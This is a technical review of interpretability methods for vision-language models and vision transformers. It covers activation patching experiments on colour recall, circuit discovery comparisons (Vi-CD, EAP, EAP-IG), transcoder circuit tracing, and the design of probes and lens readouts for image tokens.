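At the last token, patching a single head from the "here" run into the "usually" run also changed up to 74% of answers, but the reverse patch never changed more than 2.6%. Lietzow and colleagues then removed the 8 to 24 heads in each model that most strongly promoted the other run's answer. This changed 68–96% of answers to the "usually" question and only 0.8–7.5% of answers to the "here" question. They conclude that these models answer from the image by default and need a small set of heads to answer from memory.

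### Replacing every position gives the donor's answer

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues would have got much the same 60–84% figure at any layer, so it is not evidence that they had found an important one.

Call the run that supplies the activations the donor. Let $h_\ell(x)$ be the residual states at all positions after layer $\ell$ on input $x$, and let $G_\ell$ be the rest of the network. If no new image information enters later, then

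$$\mathrm{logits}(x) = G_\ell\big(h_\ell(x)\big)$$

Replacing every state with the donor's gives

$$G_\ell\big(h_\ell(x')\big) = \mathrm{logits}(x')$$

where $x'$ is the donor's input. The next-token output is exactly the donor's, whichever layer the experimenter chose. A plot of flip rate against layer would be flat, so a high rate at one layer localizes nothing.

The patch reproduces the donor's output exactly only for the next token. In a longer answer, the model also uses keys and values that the layers before the patch computed from the original input, so later words can differ from the donor's. The match also fails when image features enter after the patched layer, as they can in Llama-3.2-Vision and Qwen3-VL.

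Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' procedure meets the conditions because they swapped the states at all positions at one layer, in models that take in the image only at the decoder's input. Where the model had first given the image's colour, 79–94% of answers flipped, which is roughly how often one would expect a VLM to name the usual colour when shown an ordinary picture. They also report no flips from "yellow" to "blue" in 900 samples and take this as confirmation that the effect runs in one direction, but such a flip would require the donor run to call a yellow banana blue.

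The full patch changed the output in some way for 96–100% of items, which is harder to explain. Judging from the other figures, each model's answer before patching wasn't the image's colour for between 9 and 27 of its 100 items. If the model had already answered "yellow", an exact swap should usually have left that answer unchanged. Perhaps many of these first answers were some third colour, or the count compares whole sentences, or the code did something other than a plain swap. The paper doesn't link to code that would settle this, and the appendix it cites for the last-token results doesn't contain the details.

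A full swap is still a useful test of the code. Bhutani and colleagues require that restoring all the clean states at the first patchable point reproduce the clean answer. If it doesn't, the patch is faulty or image information is entering the model somewhere else.

The same reasoning limits what last-token patching can show. The next token depends only on the last position's state after the final layer, so swapping that state must also give the donor's answer. This is true of every one of these models, so an experiment can only discover how early in the model patching starts to work.

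### Patching image and text tokens separately

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also patched the image tokens and the text tokens separately. These results are more informative because each patch keeps the original information in the other group of tokens. The output is therefore no longer guaranteed to match the donor's, and depends on where the colour information is at that layer. The table shows how many of 100 answers flipped from the image's colour to the usual colour.

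| Model | All tokens | Image tokens only | Text tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus-Pro 7B | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 60 | 58 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 68 | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| InternVL2 8B | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| InternVL2 26B | 72 | 72 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 73 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

In seven of the nine models, patching the image tokens works about as well as patching everything. At these layers, the colour that determines the answer is still in the image tokens.

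Nooralahzadeh and colleagues go further and say that text tokens provide no causal information about the answer. Their own results for Qwen2-VL 7B count against this. If the text tokens held nothing about the colour, patching only the image tokens should have produced the same 82 flips as patching everything, not 57. The text tokens probably held enough information about the blue banana to prevent a flip in some cases, though not enough to cause one on their own. InternVL2 8B shows a similar but smaller gap.

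Both gaps disappear in the larger versions of these models, which Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute to scale. Depth is another possible explanation, because the crossover layer also comes earlier in the larger versions. It moves from 66% to 37% of the way through InternVL2, and from 71% to 57% in Qwen2-VL. Patching earlier leaves fewer layers before the patch in which colour information can reach the text tokens. Depth can't be the whole explanation, though, since LLaVA-OneVision has its crossover at 60% and shows almost no gap.

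Which tokens matter also depends on the task. In Salazar and colleagues' paired tests, Qwen3-VL-4B named objects from the image tokens but relied on the question tokens for spatial relations. Patching one layer at a time showed that the spatial information moved to the question tokens in the middle layers. Naming a colour is probably more like naming an object than judging a spatial relation, so the near-zero results for text tokens may not apply to questions about position.

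Salazar and colleagues also tested the connections between groups by blocking attention at every layer. When the last token couldn't attend to the image, accuracy on photographs changed by no more than 3.6 points on any task, even object naming. Blocking attention, like their noise test, can therefore make the model fall back on another route. When the question tokens couldn't attend to the image, accuracy on spatial relations in photographs fell by 34.9 points.

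### Do the two studies conflict?

Most of the disagreement disappears once the layer and the patch direction are matched.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues give the patched layer for three models in their worked examples: layer 12 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5, layer 19 of 32 in InternVL2 and layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2-VL. Each is one or two layers before the average crossover, so they swapped the last token's state shortly before it usually begins to favour the colour in the image, when it held little colour information to replace.

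Their patch also pushes the answer from the image's colour towards the usual colour. The corresponding patch in Lietzow and colleagues' experiments goes from the "usually" run into the "here" run. It didn't change half of the answers until about three-quarters of the way through the Qwen models, and later in the others. In LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma 3B, it did so only at the final layer, where the swap is guaranteed to work.

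The results for the opposite direction are harder to reconcile by depth alone, because patching in that direction changed half of LLaVA-NeXT's answers by layer 12, close to the crossover at 12.7 that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report for the same model. A likely explanation is that the two studies vary different things. When the prompts differ, the last token can carry the instruction to report what is in the picture before it carries any colour, and later layers can then fetch the colour from the image tokens. When both runs ask the same question, there is no such instruction to transfer. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that the asymmetry they found may partly reflect how the model handles the two prompts.

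They also changed the image while keeping the prompt the same, which is the closest match to the other study. Last-token patches again had most of their effect in the second half of the network, in a window that began 52–76% of the way through. This is good evidence that last-token patching can detect a change in the image if the patched layers are deep enough.

Component type explains much less. The residual state includes the output of every earlier head at that position, so if swapping the whole state has no effect, swapping one of those heads is unlikely to have one either, unless other components were cancelling it. The heads that Lietzow and colleagues found are also mostly in late layers. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, 17 of the 21 are in layer 19 or later, and in LLaVA-NeXT the earliest is in layer 13.

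This explanation combines results from two studies that used different models and counted changes differently. Lietzow and colleagues count any new top answer, while the 0–1% figure includes only changes from the image's colour to the usual one. Patching the last token at every layer of the nine models, using the blue and yellow bananas, would test the explanation directly.

*Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) seems to provide independent evidence against patching single positions. Zhang patched the first token, the last image token or the last text token in the middle layers of three VLMs. This corrected 0 of 50 wrong answers in LLaVA-1.5, 0 of 44 in Qwen2.5-VL and at most 1 of 50 at any one site in InternVL3.

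However, the choice of donors makes this result almost inevitable. The questions were yes/no questions about whether an object was present. Each donor was a question that the model had answered correctly and whose right answer was the opposite of the recipient's. If the model wrongly answers "no" to the recipient question, the donor's answer is also "no", so a perfect transfer would leave the wrong answer in place, and Zhang would count it as a failure. A patching test needs a donor whose answer differs from the one the model already gives to the recipient question.

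### Is last-token patching the standard for text?

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe last-token patching as the usual method for language models and cite the original work on tracing factual recall. In that work, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as the name of a landmark, and restored hidden states at every token, not just the last, and at every layer. They found strong effects at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where MLP blocks mattered most, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers, where attention mattered more.

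The image tokens in a VLM play much the same role as the subject's tokens in that experiment. Patching only the last token of a text prompt before the fact had reached it would probably have a small effect too. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues didn't run a text-only comparison, so their results don't show that VLMs differ from language models in this respect.

A full sweep can also reveal steps that a last-token patch would miss. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) patched each text token at each layer separately. The most effective site was a token for a shape at layers 16–20, followed by a colon at layers 23–29. At the shape token, swapping the outputs of 16 heads produced the predicted answer in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads from the same layers. From layer 30 onwards, patching the colon copied the donor's answer letter, so the same token can hold an intermediate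 result at one depth and the finished answer a few layers later.

### A site-selection protocol

A benchmark can use the same procedure for language models and VLMs:

1. **Group the tokens by role.** Nikankin and colleagues' division into data, query and generation positions works for both. Template markers should have their own group, because Salazar and colleagues suspect that unblocked special tokens carried image information past some of their attention blocks.
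2. **Sweep every group through the layers, in both directions.** Swap the whole residual state of one group at one layer at a time. If this costs too much, start with about eight layers and add more where the effect changes quickly, as Bhutani and colleagues did.
3. **Run the two swaps with known results.** Replacing all positions at one layer, and replacing the last token after the final layer, should both reproduce the donor's next-token output. In a cross-attention model, the full swap must also replace the image features that later layers read.
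4. **Only then test heads and MLP blocks.** Look for them at the positions and layers leading up to a change in the map, and patch them together as well as separately.
5. **Report the whole map.** Give the effect for every group and layer, along with how often the unpatched donor gives the target answer. The best cell alone is misleading, since the experimenter chose it after seeing the results.

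Grouping tokens reduces the number of runs a sweep needs. In a 32-layer decoder with 256 image tokens and 40 other tokens, patching every position separately takes 9,472 runs per pair of inputs in each direction, while patching four groups takes 128. Groups also make text and images easier to compare, because a list of seven words and a picture of 256 tokens each count as one site. However, a group can contain a few important tokens among many irrelevant ones, and patching them together doesn't show which ones matter. Any group with a large effect is therefore worth splitting, for example into the object's patches and the background.

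For a ViT classifier, the natural groups are the patches that show the object, the remaining patches and the class token.

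## Circuit discovery methods moved from language models to vision models

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether circuit discovery methods rank the same on images as on text. It introduces Vi-CD, a method for ViTs, and compares it with EAP and EAP-IG. Vi-CD selects connections between components, as most text methods do, whereas earlier circuit work on vision models mostly selected neurons, channels or features. Its results can therefore at least be compared with those of text methods.

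### How Vi-CD finds a circuit

Vi-CD adapts ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), a language-model method that removes connections one at a time and keeps those the model seems to need.

1. **Simplify the graph.** All the heads in a layer share one input node, although each head still sends its output separately. For a ViT-B, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, this leaves 2,041 edges instead of 11,611. The cost is that a circuit can't show two heads in the same layer reading from different sources.
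2. **Pair the images.** Each photograph has an inpainted twin that shows plausible background in place of the object. The pairs come from ForAug, an existing dataset of edited ImageNet photographs. Each search uses 128 photographs of one class, all of which the model classifies correctly.
3. **Test each edge.** The experimenter replaces what one edge carries with its value from the inpainted twin. If the class's logit barely changes, the edge stays replaced for the rest of the search.
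4. **Score what remains.** The score is the share of the class's images that the model still classifies correctly when only the circuit's edges carry information from the original photograph.

At any point in the search, component $v$ receives

$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_{u}\left[i_{uv}\,r_u(x) + (1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde{x})\right]$$

where $r_u$ is the output of an earlier component $u$, $x$ is the photograph, $\tilde{x}$ is its inpainted twin, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge is still in the circuit and 0 otherwise.

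The threshold for "barely changes" differs by class and model. Żukowska and colleagues set it so that circuits kept over 80% of the model's performance. Their "target logit difference" seems to be the change in one class's logit, whereas text benchmarks use the gap between two answers. For OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, a class's logit is the dot product of the image's vector and the class name's vector.

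The score uses only images of the target class, so a circuit that classified every image as a zebra would get a perfect score for "zebra". In one follow-up test that partly addresses this weakness, Żukowska and colleagues merged the circuits for two classes and report that the merged circuit could distinguish the two classes without further training.

### The comparison on two image models

Żukowska and colleagues ran Vi-CD, EAP, EAP-IG and random pruning on the same simplified graph in two models, a ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels and OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 image encoder.

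On the supervised ViT-B, Vi-CD reached nearly perfect accuracy with under 10% of edges. EAP-IG needed far more edges for similar accuracy, and EAP stayed close to random pruning. On OpenCLIP, Vi-CD again did well with very small circuits, while the other methods had low accuracy until they kept a much larger share of the edges. Overall, Vi-CD's circuits were about ten times sparser than EAP-IG's at comparable accuracy. EAP-IG consistently beat EAP, and its results differed little between 3, 5 and 10 gradient steps.

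The gap between Vi-CD and EAP-IG is too large to be explained by a few unusual images, but it may have been measured on fewer classes than it seems. The main text describes circuits for every ImageNet class, while the appendix gives pruning thresholds for only 20, nine of which are dog breeds or varieties.

Vi-CD is also much slower than either gradient method, because it has to patch every edge at least once.

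### Do repeated searches find the same circuit?

Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search 20 times per class, each time with a different sample of 128 images. Two circuits for the same class had a Jaccard similarity (intersection over union) of 0.6 to 0.8. If the circuits are equal in size, 75–89% of each one's edges also appear in the other.

Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable in both models. Stability rose steadily as the sample grew from 8 images to 128, so some of the remaining variation is probably sampling noise that more images would remove. Żukowska and colleagues favour another explanation, that the model has several overlapping sets of connections that can do the same job. The search could also contribute, since removing one of two interchangeable edges early makes the other look essential.

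Text and vision circuits appear about equally stable after correcting for chance overlap, although text circuits have higher raw similarity scores. In Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, EAP-IG circuits from resampled text data had Jaccard similarities of 0.80 to 0.92 across six language models and two tasks. But those circuits kept 70% of all components, and two random sets of that size would have a similarity of 0.54. The chance correction that Nikankin and colleagues used for text and image circuits lowers the text range to 0.57–0.83. The same correction gives 0.58–0.79 for Vi-CD if its circuits contain about 10% of edges. The comparison is rough because one study counted components and the other counted edges.

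Circuits for related classes also overlapped more than circuits for unrelated ones. The Pembroke corgi circuit was closer to the Cardigan corgi circuit than to the revolver circuit, and the revolver circuit was closest to the rifle circuits. So the method finds something specific to the class.

### Steering as a check on the circuits

A circuit that the model uses should also be a good place to intervene. Żukowska and colleagues tested this with typographic attacks, in which writing "orange" on a picture of something else makes CLIP label it an orange. They found circuits for 13 such words, using pairs of images with and without the text. For each component in a circuit, they computed the average change the text caused in its activations, then removed that direction from them.

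They increased the strength until the attack's success rate had fallen by about 90%, so the size of that fall partly reflects their choice. The loss of accuracy is more informative. For large text, attack success fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Accuracy on the attacked images rose from 34.7% to 50.0%. With circuits from text placed around the border, clean accuracy fell more, from 57.1% to 49.9%.

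The circuits for large text, small text and border text may all have been tested on large-text images. The attack's reported success rate before steering was about 39% for all three kinds of text. But in a separate table in the same paper, the rates averaged over the 12 words with detailed results are 39% for large text, 61% for small text and 67% for border text.

The control experiments support the identified circuits. Steering the same number of random edges reduced attacks much less than steering the circuit's edges, and steering edges outside the circuit helped only when it also badly damaged the model.

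In a retrieval test, the model had to match images to captions, some of which contained inserted weapon words. Steering with the weapon circuits cut wrong matches to those captions from 11.7% to between 4.9% and 5.7%. Steering with random edges, the control, cut them to about 9%, roughly two-fifths of the same improvement. A before-and-after comparison without this control would have overstated the circuits' contribution.

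The steering results are good evidence that Vi-CD's circuits are better than random ones. They don't show whether Vi-CD's circuits are better than EAP-IG's, because Żukowska and colleagues didn't steer with EAP-IG's circuits. Steering also edits the output of the component where an edge starts, so it probably tests the choice of components more than the choice of edges.

### Is this a different ranking from text?

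EAP-IG outperforms EAP on both language and vision models, though its lead on language models is narrow on some metrics. EAP scores close to random on ViT-B, whereas on language models it does far better than random edge scores on *MIB*'s distance metric.

EAP sometimes performs poorly on language models too. Its CPR for Qwen-2.5 on the IOI task was 0.26, when a method that recovers nothing would get 0.25. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced EAP-IG, reports that on subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuit had poor faithfulness at about 250 edges, while those from EAP-IG and exact patching did well. This was probably because EAP had missed one crucial edge from the input to the first MLP block.

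The ranking of sequential search looks like a clearer reversal between language models and ViTs. In language models, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) found that EAP recovered known circuits better than ACDC. In ViTs, ACDC's descendant easily beat EAP. But the language-model result measured recovery of known circuits, which is a different test from faithfulness. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* reports that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the components in the hand-found IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%.

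A newer result on text is also inconclusive. Seth and colleagues measured a patching score of 1.00 for EAP and 0.21 for ACDC on IOI in GPT-2. They attribute ACDC's low score to having to convert its edges into a fixed number of whole components.

The designs of the two main comparisons differ in nearly every respect.

| | *MIB*, language models | Żukowska and colleagues, ViTs |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Prefer the right answer to one other answer | Pick one class out of 1,000 |
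| Replacement activations | From an input that often has a different right answer | From the same image without the object |
| Score | Logit difference recovered | Accuracy on images of the class |
| Inputs to attention | Separate for each head | Shared by all heads in a layer |
| Sequential edge search | Not included | Vi-CD |
| Who ran it | A team including two of EAP-IG's three developers | The developers of Vi-CD |

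The choice of score alone could explain much of EAP's poor results. Suppose the zebra logit is 10 with the full model and 0 with everything patched, and the best rival class stays at 6. A circuit that brings the zebra logit back to 5 has recovered half of it but scores zero accuracy on that image, while one that reaches 7 gets full credit. EAP's circuits could therefore recover far more of the logit than random circuits do and still have similar accuracy.

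There is also a plausible reason for EAP to do worse on inpainted images. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the true effect of changing an activation $a$ by $\delta$ as

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \text{smaller terms}$$

where $M$ is the output score and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. If $\delta$ triples in size, the estimate triples but the main error grows ninefold. Erasing a zebra changes many patches at once, which could easily move activations further than swapping one name does.

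This is untested, since Zhang and Wang studied only language models, but their reliability score offers a way to check. The score is the second term divided by the first, calculated for each component, and it requires only one extra backward pass. If the scores are much worse for inpainted images than for swapped names, the size of the edit is a likely cause.

Even then, approximation error wouldn't explain all of Vi-CD's advantage over EAP. Unlike EAP, Vi-CD measures effects exactly and measures each one after making the earlier removals. On Qwen-2.5, exact patching without this sequential search performed worse than EAP-IG, so the sequential search may matter more than exact measurement.

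### A cleaner experiment

GPT-2 Small and ViT-B both have 12 layers of 12 heads, so the same simplification gives both a graph of 2,041 edges. That makes them a convenient pair for a fair test:

1. **Methods.** Run random scores, EAP, EAP-IG, exact patching of each edge separately, and the sequential search on both models. The last two together separate the benefit of exact effects from the benefit of searching in sequence.
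2. **Task.** Use a matched task with the same small set of answers, such as counting, and give both models a simple classification head.
3. **Corruption.** Use counterfactuals with a specific new answer in both. Then repeat the test with the relevant object or word removed in both.
4. **Scores.** Report CPR, CMD and accuracy for every method at the same circuit sizes, on held-out inputs that include every answer.
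5. **Fairness.** Give each method the same number of input pairs and the same tuning budget, repeat the search on resampled data, and have someone other than the methods' developers run it.

If the order of the methods differed between the models under both kinds of corruption and on all the scores, the test would be an unlikely explanation. The models' training could still explain the difference, so the next step would be to run the same methods on the text and image versions of a task inside one VLM. A decoder with 28 layers of 28 heads has 23,577 edges under this scheme. The sequential search would need at least that many runs over the data for each version, which would take a lot of compute but is feasible.

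### Circuit tracing in a vision-language model

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extends circuit tracing, a different kind of circuit method, from text to images. Circuit tracing explains one output at a time, and its units are learned features instead of attention heads and MLP blocks. It relies on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input.

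After replacing every MLP block with a transcoder, the researcher freezes the attention patterns and normalisation at their values for one prompt. The network is then linear around that prompt, and the contribution of feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is simply

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of all the frozen paths between them. The resulting graph shows what attention carried from one position to another, but not why a head attended there. That is a bigger omission in a VLM than in a text model, because attention is what brings the image to the words.

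Yang and colleagues worked on Gemma-3-4B, an adapter VLM, and had to change several parts of the text procedure:

- **Training data.** They trained the transcoders on captioned photographs and visual questions as well as text. These transcoders left less of the MLP output unexplained than text-only ones did, especially in the middle layers. But each set was tested on its own kind of data, so this doesn't measure how badly text-only transcoders do on images.
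- **Direction of attention.** Gemma-3's image tokens can attend to later image tokens as well as earlier ones, so the graph had to allow connections in both directions.
- **Naming the features.** A researcher can name a text feature by reading the words that activate it, but an image token has no readable content. Yang and colleagues used attention maps from the image encoder to guess which region each token represented. They admit that these maps sometimes miss the relevant region.
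- **Cost.** Text tools compute examples for every feature in advance. Yang and colleagues did this only for features in the graph at hand, and about 1,000 features still took 20 hours of processing on an H100 graphics chip.

People then grouped similar features by hand to make a readable circuit.

The main published check used the prompt "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars. Yang and colleagues suppressed the Mars features in the middle layers and switched on Earth features taken from the circuit for a picture of Earth. Later features and the final answer changed to Earth, which shows that the features they changed can control the answer. However, the researchers judged such results by inspection, and they say the amount of human work makes quantitative evaluation difficult.

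These interventions were also run on the model with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks, so whether the results apply to the original model depends on how closely the two match. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), replacing all 12 MLP blocks of a CLIP image encoder lowered accuracy on simple icons only slightly, from 74.3% to 72.9%. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), replacing the late layers of a ViT-B/32 did little harm, but replacing every layer for every token degraded the model. A good match on one dataset doesn't guarantee a good match on another.

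In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) ran more checks on the same Gemma model. They used transcoders and SAEs to each pick the ten image patches that mattered most for a word in a caption, then removed those patches. In the examples they show, removing the transcoder's patches lowered the word's probability more than removing the SAE's.

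The control inputs were questions like "What is 20 + 30?" paired with unrelated photographs. Removing the top patches had almost no effect, but removing any patches would have almost no effect if the model ignored the picture. The traced graphs had very few connections from the image to the answer, which is the more useful result.

They also tried to predict hallucinations from the shape of the graphs, using 150 answers. The classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one, was 0.68. Their random baseline scored 0.55 instead of the expected 0.5, which gives an idea of the noise. A graph can be useful for prediction without describing the mechanism correctly, so even a strong result would not show that the graphs are accurate.

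Neither Gemma study measures how much of the model's behaviour is preserved by traced circuits of different sizes, so transcoder circuits can't yet be ranked against Vi-CD's or EAP-IG's. A benchmark could easily quantify the Mars test by running it on a few hundred pairs of pictures and counting how often the original model gives the new answer. It could then compare that count with the result of changing the same number of random active features in the same layers.

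## Comparing probes and learned directions across text and images

Training a probe takes only stored activations and labels, while finding a circuit takes many runs of a model on paired inputs. Researchers can therefore probe almost any layer of almost any model, including a plain ViT, and easily collect scores for both text and images. Comparing those scores is harder, because small differences in probe training can change a probe's accuracy as much as a real difference between models does.

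### Giving both probes the same chance

In a matched counting task, the text and image probes should predict the same counts from the same number of examples. The text and image versions of each item should also be in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, a probe trained on text and tested on images would be tested on image versions of items from its training data.

The best penalty on large weights depends on the activations, so giving both probes the same search over penalties is fairer than giving them the same penalty. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026) tried six penalty settings for every layer, chose the best one on a tenth of the training data, and then refitted the probe on all of it. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) recommends standardising each dimension before training, because accuracy otherwise partly reflects how large the activations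 are.

Both probes also need the same capacity, and it helps to compare them at more than one capacity. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) fits a linear model, a kernel method and a small neural network to the same activations. If an image probe matches the text probe only when both are neural networks, the image activations probably hold the information in a less accessible form than the text activations do.

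When tasks have different numbers of classes, raw accuracy is misleading. Karki and colleagues rescale it as

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{100 - \text{chance}}$$

An accuracy of 55% gives a gain of 0.10 with two equally common classes, but 0.49 with nine.

Controls show where a good score comes from. The most familiar control is shuffling the labels, which reduced accuracy to about chance in Karki and colleagues' tests. Shuffling nearly always does this on held-out data unless test items have leaked into the training set, so it mainly checks the split. The random-weight control mentioned earlier is more demanding because an untrained network still passes on much of its input. Probes on trained decoders clearly outperformed this control in Singh and colleagues' shape-counting task.

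A third control keeps a suspected shortcut and removes everything else. A probe can predict the length of a word in an image from the width of the printed text alone. Karki and colleagues therefore replaced each word with a blank rectangle of the same size and subtracted the score probes achieved on the rectangles. A similar control for counting bananas would replace them with a single yellow blob of the same total area.

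### Which tokens the probe reads

A sentence can give a car's colour in one word, while the car in an image covers many patches. A probe takes one vector from each input, and the choice of vector can determine whether the text or the image version scores better.

Suppose the car is red or blue. Along the direction that separates the two colours, each token about the car has a value of +1 or −1, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Every other token has only noise. Averaging $N$ tokens, of which $k$ carry the colour, shrinks the signal to $k/N$ and the noise to $1/\sqrt{N}$. A probe that has found the right direction then has an accuracy of

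$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{k}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let the car cover 8 of 256 patches, and let the sentence have 16 tokens with one colour word.

| What the probe reads | Signal divided by noise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One car patch | 1 | 84% |
| Average of the 8 car patches | 2.8 | 99.8% |
| Average of all 256 image tokens | 0.5 | 69% |
| The colour word | 1 | 84% |
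| Average of all 16 text tokens | 0.25 | 60% |

Each car patch carries exactly as much information as the colour word. Yet text wins by 84% to 69% if the experimenter averages the image and reads the single word, and images win by 69% to 60% if the experimenter averages both. (Real patches also share some noise, such as the lighting, which averaging doesn't remove, so the 99.8% is optimistic.)

The last prompt token is another option, but it works poorly in early layers, before the information has reached it. A benchmark should report readouts for both versions from the average over all data tokens, the average over the relevant data tokens, and the last prompt token.

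### Colour that the model encodes but doesn't report

When a VLM calls a blue banana yellow, it may have failed to register the blue, or it may have registered it and answered from memory. To find out which, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained linear probes at ten depths in seven VLMs, using 493 recoloured pictures (*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*). A tenth of the way through the network, the probes' AUC was already 0.865 in LLaVA-NeXT and at least 0.939 in the others. The probes were about equally confident on pictures the models got right and wrong, with average differences of at most 0.022.

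It is less clear what the probes decoded. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would test more directly whether the models encode the colour itself or features that go with it. If their probes learned to separate recoloured pictures from ordinary ones, they could have done so partly by detecting traces of the editing.

The confidence figures may also reflect the scale of the activations. They range from 0.52 in LLaVA-NeXT to 0.99 in DeepSeek-Janus, and the seven models fall in almost the same order when ranked by how far apart their early activations are for the recoloured and ordinary pictures. A penalised probe trained on unstandardised activations would be expected to produce this pattern, but so could clearer encoding of colour in some models. In LLaVA-NeXT, equal confidence on successes and failures isn't very informative because the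 probe's confidence is barely above 0.5.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then compared seven models. The gap between the two colours' logits at the final layer had a rank correlation of 0.847 with a model's success rate, while encoding strength had a correlation of only 0.198. Both figures come from only seven models, so neither is strong evidence.

The first is close to true by definition. A picture counts as a success if the visible colour has the higher logit at the final layer, so a model with a large average gap in that colour's favour will usually have a high success rate. In the second, "encoding strength" is the distance between a model's activations for the recoloured and ordinary pictures, not a probe score. It ranges from 4 to 179 across the models, and a model with larger activations will tend to have larger distances whatever it encodes. With seven models, a correlation of 0.198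 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.65 to 0.83. Leaving out BLIP-2 alone would raise it to 0.46.

Comparisons within a model are more convincing because they avoid the problem of scale. Across ten models (the seven plus three larger ones), the average distance for successes was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the average for failures. The difference was statistically significant in four models, and in three of those the failures had the larger distance. The fourth, LLaVA-1.5 7B, had a ratio of 1.20 but only 33 failures. Weak encoding therefore doesn't seem to explain the wrong answers in most of these models.

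They tested separately, with patching experiments, whether the model uses the decoded information. Their steering experiments also show that decodability is a poor predictor of where an intervention will work. They added the average difference between activations for recoloured and ordinary pictures to every token. In InternVL2, this raised accuracy on 293 held-out pictures by 3.4 points at layer 3, but by 0.3 points or less at layers 19 and 26. The probe's AUC in this model was 1.000 at all three depths they list, from near the start to near the end.

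### Reading image tokens as words

The logit lens, described earlier, is in effect a linear probe that nobody has to train. It works reasonably well on text in late layers. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, tested how well it works on image tokens and compared it with two alternatives:

- **EmbeddingLens** finds the words whose input embeddings are most similar to the image token.
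- **LatentLens** compares the image token with words in context. Krojer and colleagues ran about three million image captions through the language model and stored the activations of their words at eight layers. The nearest stored words, from any layer, describe the image token.

They applied all three methods to 15 VLMs, nine of which they built by joining frozen image encoders to frozen language models. They gave GPT-5 each image with one patch outlined, along with the top five words from one method. GPT-5 counted the patch's token as interpretable if at least one word matched the patch, a related idea or something elsewhere in the image. Averaged over models and layers, the share of tokens counted as interpretable was 68% for LatentLens, 32% for EmbeddingLens and 24% for the logit lens.

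Krojer and colleagues checked the judge against human annotations of 1,020 cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Ordinary judging errors are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 68% to 24%. But the standard is lenient, so some words will match by luck. A benchmark should also test the judge on words retrieved for a different image and report how often those pass.

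A readout made for text understates what image tokens hold for several reasons. The logit lens uses weights the model learned for predicting the next token. On a picture of the word "couch", it returned continuations such as "potato", while LatentLens returned "couch". The logit lens's vocabulary also contains many word fragments, which describe a patch badly even when they are related to it.

Image and text representations also align at different layers. Image tokens at the decoder's input were most similar to text activations from the middle of the network, often layer 8 or 16, rather than to the input embeddings that EmbeddingLens uses. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap and also found it in all six off-the-shelf VLMs.

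LatentLens averaged 86% on Molmo-7B but only 33–35% on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues traced the worst drops to a few stored words that were the nearest neighbours of most image tokens, whatever the picture showed. This flaw could have made image tokens in larger models seem less readable. After they standardised the image and text activations separately, the two larger models and Qwen2-VL-7B stayed at roughly 50–80% across all layers. They have not tested whether the words a readout finds affect the model's answers, so these percentages are evidence only of what is decodable.

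Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on text seem to give a different result for the early layers. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected a frozen CLIP image encoder to a frozen Gemma 2 2B with a single trained linear layer. Because the language model was frozen, they could run existing SAEs for its text activations on image tokens. In early layers, the SAEs reconstructed image tokens poorly and used too many features. The reconstruction error, the number of active features and the match between feature descriptions and the image all settled at around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image tokens are misaligned with the language model's features before that point.

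The two results are compatible if image tokens enter the language model already resembling text from its deeper layers. An SAE trained only on layer 2 text would reconstruct such tokens badly, while LatentLens can match them to text from layer 8. Running a middle-layer SAE on image tokens from early layers would test this. The difference could also come from the models, because Venhoff and colleagues' VLM was fairly weak. It answered 40% of the GQA questions correctly, compared with 62% for LLaVA-1.5.

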